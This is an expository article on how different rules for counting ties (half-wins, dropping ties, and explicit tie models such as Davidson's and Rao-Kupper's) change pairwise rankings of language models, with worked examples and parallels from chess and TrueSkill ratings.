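# How the handling of ties changes pairwise comparisons of aligned language models

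## How pairwise judgments with ties become a ranking

Pairwise comparison ranks things by having a judge compare them two at a time. Sports leagues and consumer surveys have long used it, and it is now one of the main ways of ranking language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The judge, a person or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or the two tie. Each verdict is called a pairwise judgment, and one in which the judge picks a winner is called a decisive judgment.

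The standard statistical model for pairwise judgments allows only wins and losses, so whoever computes the ranking must decide how to count ties. Ties are common enough for this decision to matter. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a tie rate (the share of all judgments that are ties) of roughly 30–40% in three public datasets of human votes on chat, search and image-reading models.

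Those votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A visitor who cannot choose may continue the conversation until a winner emerges, press "tie", or press "both are bad" to indicate that neither answer is acceptable. Analysts often merge these both-bad votes with ties. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Other projects use AI judges instead. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, uses their verdicts to rank models on fact-checking.

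Leaderboards also use the word "tie" to compare models overall. Arena, the company that now runs the site, publishes the range of ranks each model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in the scores, and describes models as tied on that basis. The rules for counting ties apply only to verdicts on two answers to one prompt, not to these ties between models, which summarise thousands of votes.

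### What "aligned" means in a preference ranking

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences, and a model that behaves as people want is usually called aligned. A pairwise ranking measures only whether judges prefer the model's answers. Judges can prefer an answer that is false or that a careful developer would not want the model to give. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study assessed helpfulness and overlooked safety.

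When Arena began to score the factual accuracy of answers alongside the votes, it found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy scores and vote scores and called the signals "largely orthogonal". Part of the reason is that a refusal containing no information also contains no errors, so it scores perfectly for accuracy, yet voters dislike it. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates the accuracy ranking to July 2026 and lists an index, added in October, of how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively present work as complete. A vote between two chat answers does not directly record any of these behaviors. Changing how ties are treated can therefore alter how well liked a model appears, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe or honest.

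### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest summary of pairwise judgments is a win rate. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40 has a win rate of 60%. But the win rate depends on the opponents, so a mediocre model compared only with weak ones will have a high win rate. Raw win rates are therefore not comparable on a site such as Chatbot Arena, where models are added and removed and some pairs are compared far more often than others.

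The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor a single strength score. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. Its central assumption is that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Write d for the score of model A minus the score of model B. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

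If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is 1 higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences and the predictions unchanged, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score by convention. The assumption also lets us predict results for models that have never been compared with each other. If A's score is 1 above that of a third model, and B's is 0.4 above it, then A's score is 0.6 above B's, and A should beat B about 65% of the time.

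To find the scores, analysts use maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the verdicts actually observed would have been most probable. For a single pair the calculation fits on one line. Suppose A beats B W times and loses L times, and let p stand for A's chance of winning. The logarithm of the probability of those results, leaving out a constant, is

W log p + L log(1 − p)

This expression is largest where W/p equals L/(1 − p), which gives p = W/(W + L). The fitted chance of winning is therefore the observed win rate, and the fitted score difference is the natural logarithm of W/L. Sixty wins and forty losses give a difference of ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

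With many models there is no such formula. Software adds up the terms for every pair and adjusts all the scores together until the total stops rising. At that point, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of the site showing that pair, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the result.

Leaderboards rarely print scores in this form. They convert them to the scale of the Elo system, which rates chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

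P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is A's lead in points. For a single pair it equals 400 times the base-10 logarithm of W/L, so the 60–40 result above is a lead of about 70 points. A score difference in natural logarithms is converted to points by multiplying it by about 174. Adding a constant then moves every rating up or down by the same amount. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena chose the constant to give a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a rating of 1,114.

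Chatbot Arena still reports ratings on the Elo scale but no longer computes them with the Elo method. At launch, it updated ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after each game, so the results depended on the order of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that started the site, announced a switch to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the whole vote history at once. The group reasoned that chess players improve or decline while most language models stay fixed, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. The leaderboard software that LMArena, as the company was then known, later released still fits a Bradley-Terry model.

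### The half-win rule and dropping ties

Nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a tie. Two simple repairs let the analyst keep the formula.

Under the half-win rule, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss for each model. LMSYS adopted this rule when it switched to Bradley-Terry, and it is still common. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adds half of each pair's ties to both models' win counts before fitting, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* does the same with its AI judges' verdicts. Huang and colleagues describe an implementation that counts every win or loss twice and every tie as one win plus one loss. This is equivalent to the half-win rule, because doubling every weight does not change the best-fitting scores.

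Dropping ties means removing them and computing the results from decisive judgments only. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, wins and losses then have a weight of one and ties a weight of zero. (A third approach, the explicit tie model, replaces the formula with one that gives win, loss and tie each a probability.)

Counting a tie as half a win for each model draws the two models' scores towards each other, whereas dropping the tie does not affect them. Under the half-win rule, each tie adds a term proportional to log p + log(1 − p) to the quantity that the software maximises, where p is the estimated probability that one model beats the other. That term is largest when p is one half, which is when the two scores are equal.

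Some algebra shows what this does to a lead. Let w, l and t be the shares of wins, losses and ties for one model against one opponent, so that w + l + t = 1. The half-win rule gives the model a win rate of w + t/2. Its margin over an even result is

w + t/2 − 1/2 = w + t/2 − (w + l + t)/2 = (w − l)/2

The ties cancel, leaving half the gap between wins and losses. If the analyst drops ties, only the share w + l remains, which equals 1 − t. The win rate becomes w/(1 − t) and the margin is

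w/(w + l) − 1/2 = (w − l) / (2(1 − t))

This is the half-win margin divided by 1 − t. Since 1 − t is positive and never more than one, the division can enlarge the margin but cannot change its sign. For two models compared only with each other, the choice of rule therefore changes the size of the lead and never its direction. With 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, a model has a win rate of 55% under the half-win rule and 60% without the ties. On the Elo scale its lead doubles, from about 35 points to about 70, and it is ahead either way. (The larger figure rests on half as many judgments, so it is not a more certain one.)

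### How different tie rates reverse an order

Ranking more than two models requires comparing margins, and each margin has its own tie rate. For example, models A and B might each be compared with the same baseline model 100 times but never with each other. A has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties. B has 60 wins, 35 losses and 5 ties.

Under the half-win rule, A scores 60% and B scores 62.5%, so B ranks first. Without the ties, A wins 40 of 60 judgments (66.7%) and B wins 60 of 95 (63.2%), so A ranks first. Dropping the ties raises A's lead over the baseline from about 70 Elo points to about 120, and B's from about 89 to about 94. Because each model was compared only with the baseline, a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces these win rates exactly. Although A and B were never compared directly, the fit also predicts that B would beat A about 53% of the time with half-wins, and that A would beat B about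 54% of the time without ties.

The order reverses because dropping ties divides each model's half-win margin by its share of decisive judgments. A's half-win margin is 10 percentage points and B's is 12.5. Dividing them by 0.60 and 0.95 gives 16.7 and 13.2. B's margin changes little because B rarely tied. More generally, when both models lead the baseline, the order flips if the ratio of the smaller half-win margin to the larger is greater than the ratio of the corresponding decisive shares. Here those ratios are 0.80 and 0.63. The order can't reverse if both models have the same tie rate, because both margins are divided by the same number, or if A leads the baseline and B trails it, because dropping ties can't change the sign of either margin.

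Two further rules are possible. An analyst may count every tie as a loss, or count every tie as a success.

| A tie counts as | Model A | Model B | Ahead | Question that the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 60% | 62.5% | B | How far do wins outnumber losses, over all prompts? |
| Nothing | 66.7% | 63.2% | A | When the judge picks a winner, how often is it this model? |
| A loss | 40% | 60% | B | How often is this model's answer better than the baseline's? |
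| A success | 80% | 65% | A | How often is this model's answer at least as good? |

All eight percentages are correct and come from the same 200 verdicts. A company that wants to replace an old model without making any customer worse off has reason to look at the last row, where A is well ahead. A company that will pay for a new model only if people notice an improvement has reason to look at the row above it, where B leads by 20 points. The half-win rule falls between these two. If a tie is worth c wins, A scores 0.40 + 0.40c and B scores 0.60 + 0.05c, so they are equal when c is 4/7, or about 0.57. Half a win is slightly below that value, so B ranks first under the half-win rule, but A ranks first if a tie is worth more than 4/7 of a win.

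*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* defends the half-win rule as fair and balanced. This holds for a single comparison, where both models receive the same credit, but less clearly for a whole table, where a model that tied 40 times gains the equivalent of 20 wins and a model that tied five times gains 2.5.

Dropping ties also implicitly sets a value for c. It gives the same win rate as keeping the ties and crediting each one at the model's own win rate in decisive judgments, which is 0.667 for A and 0.632 for B. In effect, dropping ties assumes that the tied prompts would have split in the same proportion as the others if the judge had been forced to choose.

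A high tie rate is not enough by itself to flip a ranking. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) simulated artificial ties among five models ranked by chrF, a measure of character-level similarity to a reference text. The simulation raised the probability of a tie from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 1,000 trials at each step. When half of all outcomes were ties, the resulting rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 with the models' average rankings. A likely reason is that ties occurring at the same rate in every pair shrink all half-win margins by the same factor, which preserves the order apart from noise. However, the paper also reports that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly on real data with many draws. This may be partly because real ties can be more common in some pairs than in others, a possibility the simulation does not test.

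The top model's lead can also be very small. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. First place can therefore depend on a few votes, and a rule for ties changes the weight of a third of all votes. But they searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so a new rule for ties would not necessarily have the same effect.

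### What a tie can mean

The choice between rules would be easier if a tie always meant the same thing. It can mean at least three.

A judge who understands both answers may find them equally good. Such a tie is evidence that the models are close, at least on that prompt. The half-win rule uses this evidence by drawing the models' scores together, whereas dropping the tie discards it. If A matched a strong baseline on 40 of 100 prompts, a buyer would want to know.

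A tie can also occur because the prompt cannot separate the models. A weak model and a strong one will both name the capital of France correctly, so their tie reflects the easiness of the question more than the ability of either model. Tang and colleagues argue that most ties in arena votes are of this kind, and that rating systems are wrong to treat them as signs of equal ability. The same pair of models can look close or far apart depending on the topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model, on small samples of prompts from different subjects, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming in Python and 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. Hard prompts can also hide a difference between models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a study of models answering questions with known solutions,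 defines a tie as a question that both models get right or both get wrong, so its ties include both questions that were too easy and questions that were too hard.

Dropping ties seems natural if they come from the prompts, but the example of A and B shows that they may also depend on the model. Suppose both models faced the baseline on the same 100 prompts. B won or lost on 95 of them, so at least 35 of the prompts on which A tied can produce a winner, and A's ties on those prompts are evidence about A. If instead each model faced its own set of prompts, as happens when visitors to a website type whatever they like, A may have drawn more easy questions, and its high tie rate may not be evidence about A at all.

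Finally, the judge may be unable to decide, either because they lack the knowledge or patience to tell which answer is better or because they see merits in both that no common standard can compare. Chiang and colleagues had experts relabel a sample of votes and found that two experts agreed on 79% to 90% of comparisons. They attributed most of the disagreement to prompts with no correct answer, where a reader could argue for either response. A judge who finds both arguments convincing may well vote for a tie.

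Both-bad votes are a further complication, since two unacceptable answers can be equally bad or can both fail because the prompt was too hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a coded version of Chatbot Arena data, scores a both-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss. It follows the half-win rule for ordinary ties, scoring a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

When a tie reflects an undecided judge, it is best treated as a missing measurement. Counting every tie as a loss gives the lowest win rate that a better-informed judge could have produced, and counting every tie as a win gives the highest, assuming the decisive verdicts stand. The range is 60% to 65% for B and 40% to 80% for A. A's range contains B's, so if the judge was merely undecided on those 40 prompts, the verdicts do not settle which model is better, and any ranking of the two depends on how the rule counts ties.

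## Statistical models that give ties their own probability

Between 1960 and 1977, statisticians developed the standard explicit tie models, which give ties their own probability. Paired comparisons then came largely from taste tests and consumer research, where people often cannot say which of two samples they prefer. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, criticized methods that prohibited ties, ignored them, or split them equally or at random between the two products.

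Glenn and David published a tie model in 1960, Rao and Kupper in 1967, and Davidson in 1970. According to Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, all three papers illustrated their models with data from a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon (carbon paper, according to Bradley (1982) in *Paired Comparisons*), two at a time. The models make different assumptions about what a tie is, and these assumptions determine how a tie affects the scores.

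### Ties as differences too small to notice

Glenn and David built on an older model, due to Thurstone and Mosteller, in which a judge forms a noisy impression of each item and picks the one with the better impression. The difference between the two impressions varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal curve centred on the true difference in merit. Without ties, this amounts to assuming that the judge can perceive any difference, however small. The 1959 dissertation drops that assumption by adding a threshold, written here as τ. If the perceived difference lies between −τ and τ, the judge declares a tie. With d for the true difference and Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve lying below x, the probabilities are

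P(win) = Φ(d − τ)

P(loss) = Φ(−d − τ)

and a tie takes up the rest. The dissertation estimates the threshold and the merits together by least squares.

Rao and Kupper applied the same idea to the Bradley-Terry model. Some judges, they wrote, in words that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes, "may not be able to express any real preference" because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough". Their model has one extra parameter, θ, which is at least 1. If d is again the difference between two models' scores, then

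P(win) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(win) × P(loss)

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains that these formulas follow if the judge estimates d with some error and declares a tie whenever the estimate is within a threshold, ln θ, of zero. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. When θ is 2, two equally strong models each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If θ is still 2 but one model's score is 1 higher, that model wins 57.6% of judgments, ties 26.9% and loses 15.5%.

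The two threshold models differ only in the distribution of the judge's error, which is normal in Glenn and David's model and logistic in Rao and Kupper's. The game-rating system TrueSkill uses a similar threshold, called a draw margin.

### Davidson's model

Davidson started from a principle about choice instead of a theory of perception. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should depend only on those two options. For pairwise judgments, this means that allowing ties should not change the odds of a win against a loss. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* points out.

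To keep it, Davidson gave the three outcomes probabilities in fixed proportions. Define a model's strength as e raised to the power of its score, and write r₁ and r₂ for the strengths of the two models. Then

P(first wins) : P(second wins) : P(tie) = r₁ : r₂ : ν√(r₁r₂)

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and the square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths. One reason to use the geometric mean is that scores are logarithms of strengths, so its logarithm is the midpoint between the two scores.

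Under the model, two equally strong language models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become rarer as their strengths move apart (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). When ν is 1, equally strong models tie a third of the time, and a model whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 50.6% of judgments, ties 30.7% and loses 18.6%.

Davidson's model can also be viewed as two steps. First, the judge decides whether to declare a tie, with a probability that depends on ν and on how far apart the two language models are. If there is no tie, the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the first language model wins. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) therefore classes Davidson's model as "gated".

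### What a tie adds to each side

Davidson's tie probability can also be written in terms of the other two probabilities, a form that *Paired comparisons with ties* uses:

P(tie) = ν × √(P(win) × P(loss))

Rao and Kupper's formula has the same product without the square root. This small difference decides how ties enter the fit. Suppose a model has W wins, L losses and T ties against one opponent. Taking logarithms and adding up the verdicts gives the quantity that the software maximises. For Davidson's model it is

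(W + T/2) log P(win) + (L + T/2) log P(loss) + T log ν

and for Rao and Kupper's it is

(W + T) log P(win) + (L + T) log P(loss) + T log(θ² − 1)

A tie counts as half a win for each side in Davidson's model and as a full win for each side in Rao and Kupper's. The full win does not favor language models that tie often, because their opponents receive it too. In both statistical models, if the tie parameter is held fixed, a tie moves the two language models' scores closer together.

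At the best fit of Davidson's model, each language model's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal the observed value, and the expected total number of ties equals the observed total. In a balanced round robin, where every language model meets every other equally often, and with a single value of ν throughout, a stronger language model has a higher expected value of wins plus half its ties. Language models with higher observed values therefore receive higher scores. Firth and colleagues note that this order is the same as in a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν.

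A Bradley-Terry fit under the half-win rule gives that order too, for the same reason. On a balanced schedule, then, switching to Davidson's model with a single ν changes the spacing of the scores and adds predictions of ties, but leaves the ranking unchanged. On an unbalanced schedule, such as Chatbot Arena's, the two rankings are not guaranteed to match. The identical rankings in the balanced case weaken one argument for switching. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* calls the half-win rule a heuristic and considers it "more natural" to model ties explicitly. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, observe that half-wins violate the model's statistical assumptions but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths.

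The scores in Rao and Kupper's model can't be calculated from a league table of total wins and ties. Fitting the model requires each language model's wins and ties against each opponent.

In the typewriter-ribbon experiment, every pair of brands received 30 judgments. The secretaries used a seven-point scale, from strong preference for one brand to strong preference for the other. When the degrees of preference are merged, the counts that Agresti reprints contain 257 decisive judgments and 43 ties, a tie rate of 14%.

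| Brand | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate with half-wins | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 17 | 22 | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 62 | 17 | 41 | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 57 | 17 | 46 | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 41 | 21 | 58 | 42.9% | 41.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 90 | 19.2% | 15.1% |

The brands rank in the same order in both columns, and would do so even if every tie counted as a loss or every tie as a win. Each brand tied between 14 and 21 times in 120 comparisons, so no particular rule could help any brand much. Bradley wrote in 1982 that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models "give very similar results in applications" and that choosing between them seemed to be a matter of intuitive appeal. His view is plausible for data like these, but it is a less reliable guide to language models, where ties can be more than twice as common and can vary more from pair to pair.

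### When dropping ties distorts a lead

Each model's assumptions, if true, also determine how discarding ties affects an analyst's results.

Under Davidson's model, if ties are discarded, the decisive judgments still estimate the right score differences. The odds of a win against a loss are r₁/r₂, or e^d, exactly as in Bradley-Terry, because the ν term cancels. The analyst loses only the information that ties would have added about how close the models are.

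Under Rao and Kupper's model, the odds among decisive judgments are

P(win) / P(loss) = e^d × (θe^d + 1) / (e^d + θ)

The fraction on the right is greater than 1 whenever d is positive and θ exceeds 1, so dropping ties exaggerates the stronger model's lead. In the example with θ equal to 2 and a score difference of 1, the true lead is 174 Elo points. The stronger model wins 57.6% of judgments and loses 15.5%. Without the ties, its odds of winning are about 3.7 to 1, which gives an apparent lead of 228 points.

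Removing ties exaggerates the stronger model's advantage because it removes the comparisons in which that advantage was smallest. A judge with a threshold declares a tie when the answers seem close, and the judge's slight preferences in those comparisons are divided almost evenly between the two models. If the same judge had to pick the better answer every time, the stronger model would win about 58% of the tied comparisons, compared with 79% of the decisive ones.

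The half-win rule also distorts the estimated lead. The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies a small true lead, where u is the tie rate between two equally strong models.

| Model that generated the verdicts | Dropping ties | Half-win rule | The two factors when u is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1 | 1 − u | 1.00 and 0.65 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1 + u | 1 − u² | 1.35 and 0.88 |

A tie rate of 35% is in the middle of the range that Tang and colleagues found in human votes. At that rate, dropping ties is exactly right if Davidson's model holds, but inflates small leads by about a third if Rao and Kupper's model holds. The half-win rule makes small leads too small under both models, but only by about 12% under Rao and Kupper's. Neither rule changes the order of language models that face the same opponent with the same u, because each rule multiplies all small leads by a single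 factor.

An experimenter could help show which model is closer to the truth by giving the tied pairs back to the judges and requiring them to choose. If the choices split in the same proportion as the decisive judgments, the result would favour Davidson's model and the practice of dropping ties. A split much closer to even would favour a threshold model.

How to handle ties also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Bradley cites Hemelrijk's 1952 result that the sign test, a simple test of whether people prefer one of two products, is most powerful when the analyst omits ties. But Bradley adds that estimating a product's potential share of a market "surely must require other considerations". Counting the customers with no preference helps a good deal in estimating how many people would switch, even though it reveals little about which product is better.

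### Adding the order of presentation

Judges may favour an answer because of where it is shown, which is called position bias. The same problem was known long before in taste tests, where the first sample can have an advantage, and in sports statistics it is called home advantage. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver proposed a correction that multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a factor γ. Order has no effect when γ is 1, but when γ is 1.5, the first of two equally strong items wins 60% of the judgments that aren't ties.

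With ties included, the proportions for a pair in which the first model is also shown first become

γr₁ : r₂ : ν√(r₁r₂)

Butler and Whelan credit Davidson and Beaver with combining ties and order in this way, while Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits a 1988 book by David. Glickman's formula splits the order advantage between the two sides, raising one strength and lowering the other by the same factor. The two versions are equivalent, because rescaling ν turns one into the other.

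Ties again drop out of the win-loss odds. If g is the natural logarithm of γ, the log-odds in favour of the first model among decisive judgments are d + g when it is shown first and d − g when it is shown second. Averaging the two removes the position bias and leaves d.

Pooling the verdicts from both orders before computing a win rate does not achieve the same thing. If d and g are both 1, the stronger model wins 88% of decisive judgments when shown first and 50% when shown second. Its pooled win rate is 69%, which corresponds to a lead of 139 Elo points instead of the true 174. Bradley made the general point in 1982 that the models for order effects do not suggest that balancing the two orders is "exactly right". Balancing removes the unfairness to either model but still understates the gap between them.

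Position bias also affects how often a judge declares a tie. In Glickman's version with ν equal to 1, an unbiased judge declares a tie between two equal models 33% of the time. A judge biased enough to favour the first answer in 90% of decisive judgments does so 23% of the time. A low tie rate may therefore reflect position bias rather than the judge's ability to tell answers apart.

Davidson and Beaver's model has also been used outside food research. *Paired comparisons with ties* describes a 1995 analysis by Matthews and Morris of four anaesthetic creams, two of them placebos, which accounted for which cream was applied first. Researchers now fit similar models to AI judges. *OSCAR* (2026) includes a version of Davidson's model that gives each judge its own tie parameter and position term, and adds terms for answer length and model family. The paper uses this version as a comparison for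 methods that code each tie as one half. *EigenBench* (2025), which uses models to judge how well other models' behaviour fits a written set of values, also gives each judge its own tendency to tie.

### Models A and B with explicit ties

The earlier example is the easiest way to see whether such a model can settle a disputed ranking. Against a baseline, A had 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, and B had 60 wins, 35 losses and 5 ties. The table compares four fits that model ties explicitly with the two simple rules, and gives the leads of A and B over the baseline in Elo points.

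| Method | A's lead | B's lead | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 70 | 89 | B |
| Dropping ties | 120 | 94 | A |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 92 | 116 | B |
| Rao-Kupper, one tie parameter | 65 | 110 | B |
| Davidson, one tie parameter per pair | 120 | 94 | A |
| Rao-Kupper, one tie parameter per pair | 85 | 89 | B |

With a single tie parameter, both models rank B first. Davidson's model had to, because A and B faced the same opponent equally often and B had more points. But the fit is poor. Davidson's model predicts about 23 ties for A and 22 for B, while the judges gave 40 and 5. A likelihood-ratio test rejects the shared tie parameter, with a statistic of about 39 against a 5% critical value of 3.84.

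The obvious remedy is to give each pair its own tie parameter, which lets both models reproduce all six counts exactly. Davidson's model then puts A first, with the same leads that dropping ties gives. This match holds for any set of comparisons, because each pair's ν can account for its ties whatever the scores are, so only the decisive judgments determine the scores. Choosing between one ν and many therefore amounts to choosing between the two simple rules, since a shared ν gives the half-win order on a balanced schedule and a separate ν for each pair gives the result of dropping ties.

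Butler and Whelan describe a compromise in which each competitor has a tie parameter, and the two parameters combine when a pair meets. They mention a 1990 study by Joe, who found that some chess players draw more often than others even after allowing for the strength of their opponents. The compromise doesn't change the result in this example, and A still comes first, because with only two pairs the individual parameters can match any two tie rates. A separate parameter for each judge would not help either if the same judges compared both models with the baseline, since A and B would then share those parameters.

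Rao and Kupper's model with separate parameters keeps B ahead of A by about four points. Each lead it estimates is the average of two others, one computed with every tie counted as a loss and one with every tie counted as a success. These are −70 and 241 points for A, which average 85, and 70 and 108 points for B, which average 89. Glenn and David's model works the same way but uses the normal curve. It also puts B first, with a lead of 0.32 standard deviations against 0.29 for A.

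Modelling ties explicitly therefore does not by itself determine the ranking. With 100 judgments per model, the statistical uncertainty in each lead is tens of points, but a larger sample would not remove the disagreement, because more judgments in the same proportions would give the same six rows.

We also can't use goodness of fit to choose between the last two rows, because both models fit the data perfectly. They differ in what they imply would have happened if the judges had been unable to declare a tie. Davidson's model implies that A would have won about 27 of its 40 tied comparisons, in line with its two-to-one record in the others, while Rao and Kupper's implies 22. That difference of five comparisons is enough to change which language model leads.

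It is also unclear what a separate threshold for each pair would mean. In Rao and Kupper's account, the threshold is a property of the judge, and it is hard to see why the same people would need a larger difference to notice that A was better than the baseline than to notice that B was. Perhaps A's answers resemble the baseline's more closely, so the judges usually perceive only small differences. If the threshold is the same for both pairs and only the spread of perceived differences varies, the identical counts imply that B's average advantage over the baseline is almost nine times A's.

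To help narrow the choice, judges could compare A with B directly. Davidson's model with separate parameters predicts an advantage for A in that comparison, while Rao and Kupper's predicts a very slight one for B. Judges could also return to the 40 prompts on which A tied and choose an answer without the option of a tie.

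## Draws in chess and football ratings

Early model leaderboards copied the way chess federations score draws. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, developed the Elo system in 1959, and FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970. The system gives each player half a point for a draw, which is the half-win rule applied to each game.

### The Elo update

For each game, a player's rating changes by

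K × (S − E)

S is the player's score: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score, calculated from the rating difference with the Elo formula given earlier. K is a constant that limits how much one game can change a rating.

If a player rated 1200 meets one rated 1000, the favourite's expected score is 0.76. With K at 32, the favourite gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 24.3 for a defeat. After a draw, the favourite loses 32 × (0.76 − 0.5), or about 8.3 points, and the opponent gains as many, so the gap shrinks from 200 points to about 183. FIDE (2023) sets K at 20 for most established players below 2400, so the favourite would lose about 5 points for the same draw.

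A draw between equally rated players leaves their ratings unchanged. Any other draw pulls the two ratings together, and some rating systems use imaginary draws for this purpose. FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating as if the player had also drawn with two opponents rated 1800, so someone who scores four out of five against opponents rated 1700 starts at 1887 instead of 1940. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier et al., 2008) describes a similar method in Rod Edwards's ratings of nineteenth-century players. Edwards treats the same player in different years as separate players and links them with imaginary draws, which keeps the estimates for neighbouring years close.

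A correct rating gap stays the same on average, even though the favourite loses points in each draw. An expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, so 0.76 could mean 60% wins, 32% draws and 8% losses. At those rates, the points the favourite gains from wins cancel the points it loses in draws and defeats.

A single draw is evidence of a smaller gap only if draws become more common as players get closer in strength. Suppose instead that 35% of games ended in draws regardless of who was playing, and that the stronger player won 76% of the rest. The stronger player's average score would be 67%, and their Elo ratings would settle about 122 points apart, although the decisive games alone imply a gap of 200. The smaller gap would still predict average scores correctly, but it would understate how often the stronger player wins decisive games.

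Elo has no parameter for draws, but its update implies a draw rate. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that the update matches Davidson's model with the tie parameter, ν, fixed at 2. If E is a player's expected score, the probabilities of a win, draw and loss are then E², 2E(1 − E) and (1 − E)², as if each game were two tosses of a coin weighted towards the favourite, with a draw when the tosses split. Equal players would draw half their games, which is too many for most chess. Dangauthier and colleagues analysed 3.5 million games from 1850 to 2006, and 30.3% were draws. The 2019 paper proposes a version of Elo with an adjustable draw parameter, which is no harder to compute.

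### Glicko and TrueSkill

The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s. It keeps Elo's half point for a draw but gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman explains in *Glicko-Boost* that uncertain ratings typically change a lot, while the opponents' ratings hardly move.

In the earlier example, suppose the favourite is a newcomer with a deviation of 200 and the opponent is an established player with a deviation of 50. Under the basic Glicko formulas, a draw lowers the favourite's rating by about 47 points and raises the opponent's by fewer than 3. If both deviations were 50, the favourite would lose fewer than 4 points, so the effect of a draw on a player's rating depends heavily on that player's deviation.

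TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service, uses the same kind of threshold as Glenn and David's model: a game ends in a draw when the two players' performances differ by less than the draw margin. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, set the margin by counting how often draws occur and working backwards. For two players of equal skill,

P(draw) = 2Φ(ε / (β√2)) − 1

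where ε is the margin, β is the standard deviation of one player's performance, and Φ is again the normal curve's cumulative share. Elo assumed a standard deviation of 200 points. With that value and a draw rate of 30.3%, the margin is about 110 points. A player with a 200-point advantage would then win 62% of games, draw 24% and lose 14%. *TrueSkill Extensions to the core model* describes a version that treats the margin as unknown and learns it from the results, which helps with a new game that has no record of draws.

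A draw moves TrueSkill ratings most when the players' estimated skills are far apart, because such a draw is the most surprising. This makes sense only if even matches produce more draws than uneven ones. Herbrich and colleagues assumed this when they tested the system on a trial version of the game Halo 2. They ranked matches by how even each system, TrueSkill or Elo, predicted they would be, then checked where the draws fell in each ranking. TrueSkill's ranking placed more of the draws among the most even matches than Elo's did in one-on-one and free-for-all games, but not in small-team games. If draws were unrelated to evenness, neither system should have had a consistent advantage in this test.

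### Playing level, personal style and the white pieces

Draws in chess depend on more than the rating gap between players. Dangauthier and colleagues noted that draws became much more common over the history of chess, that stronger players draw more, and that individuals differ considerably in how often they draw. They therefore gave each player a draw margin, and an opponent must outperform the player by more than this margin to win. This change raised the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the actual game results by about 9%.

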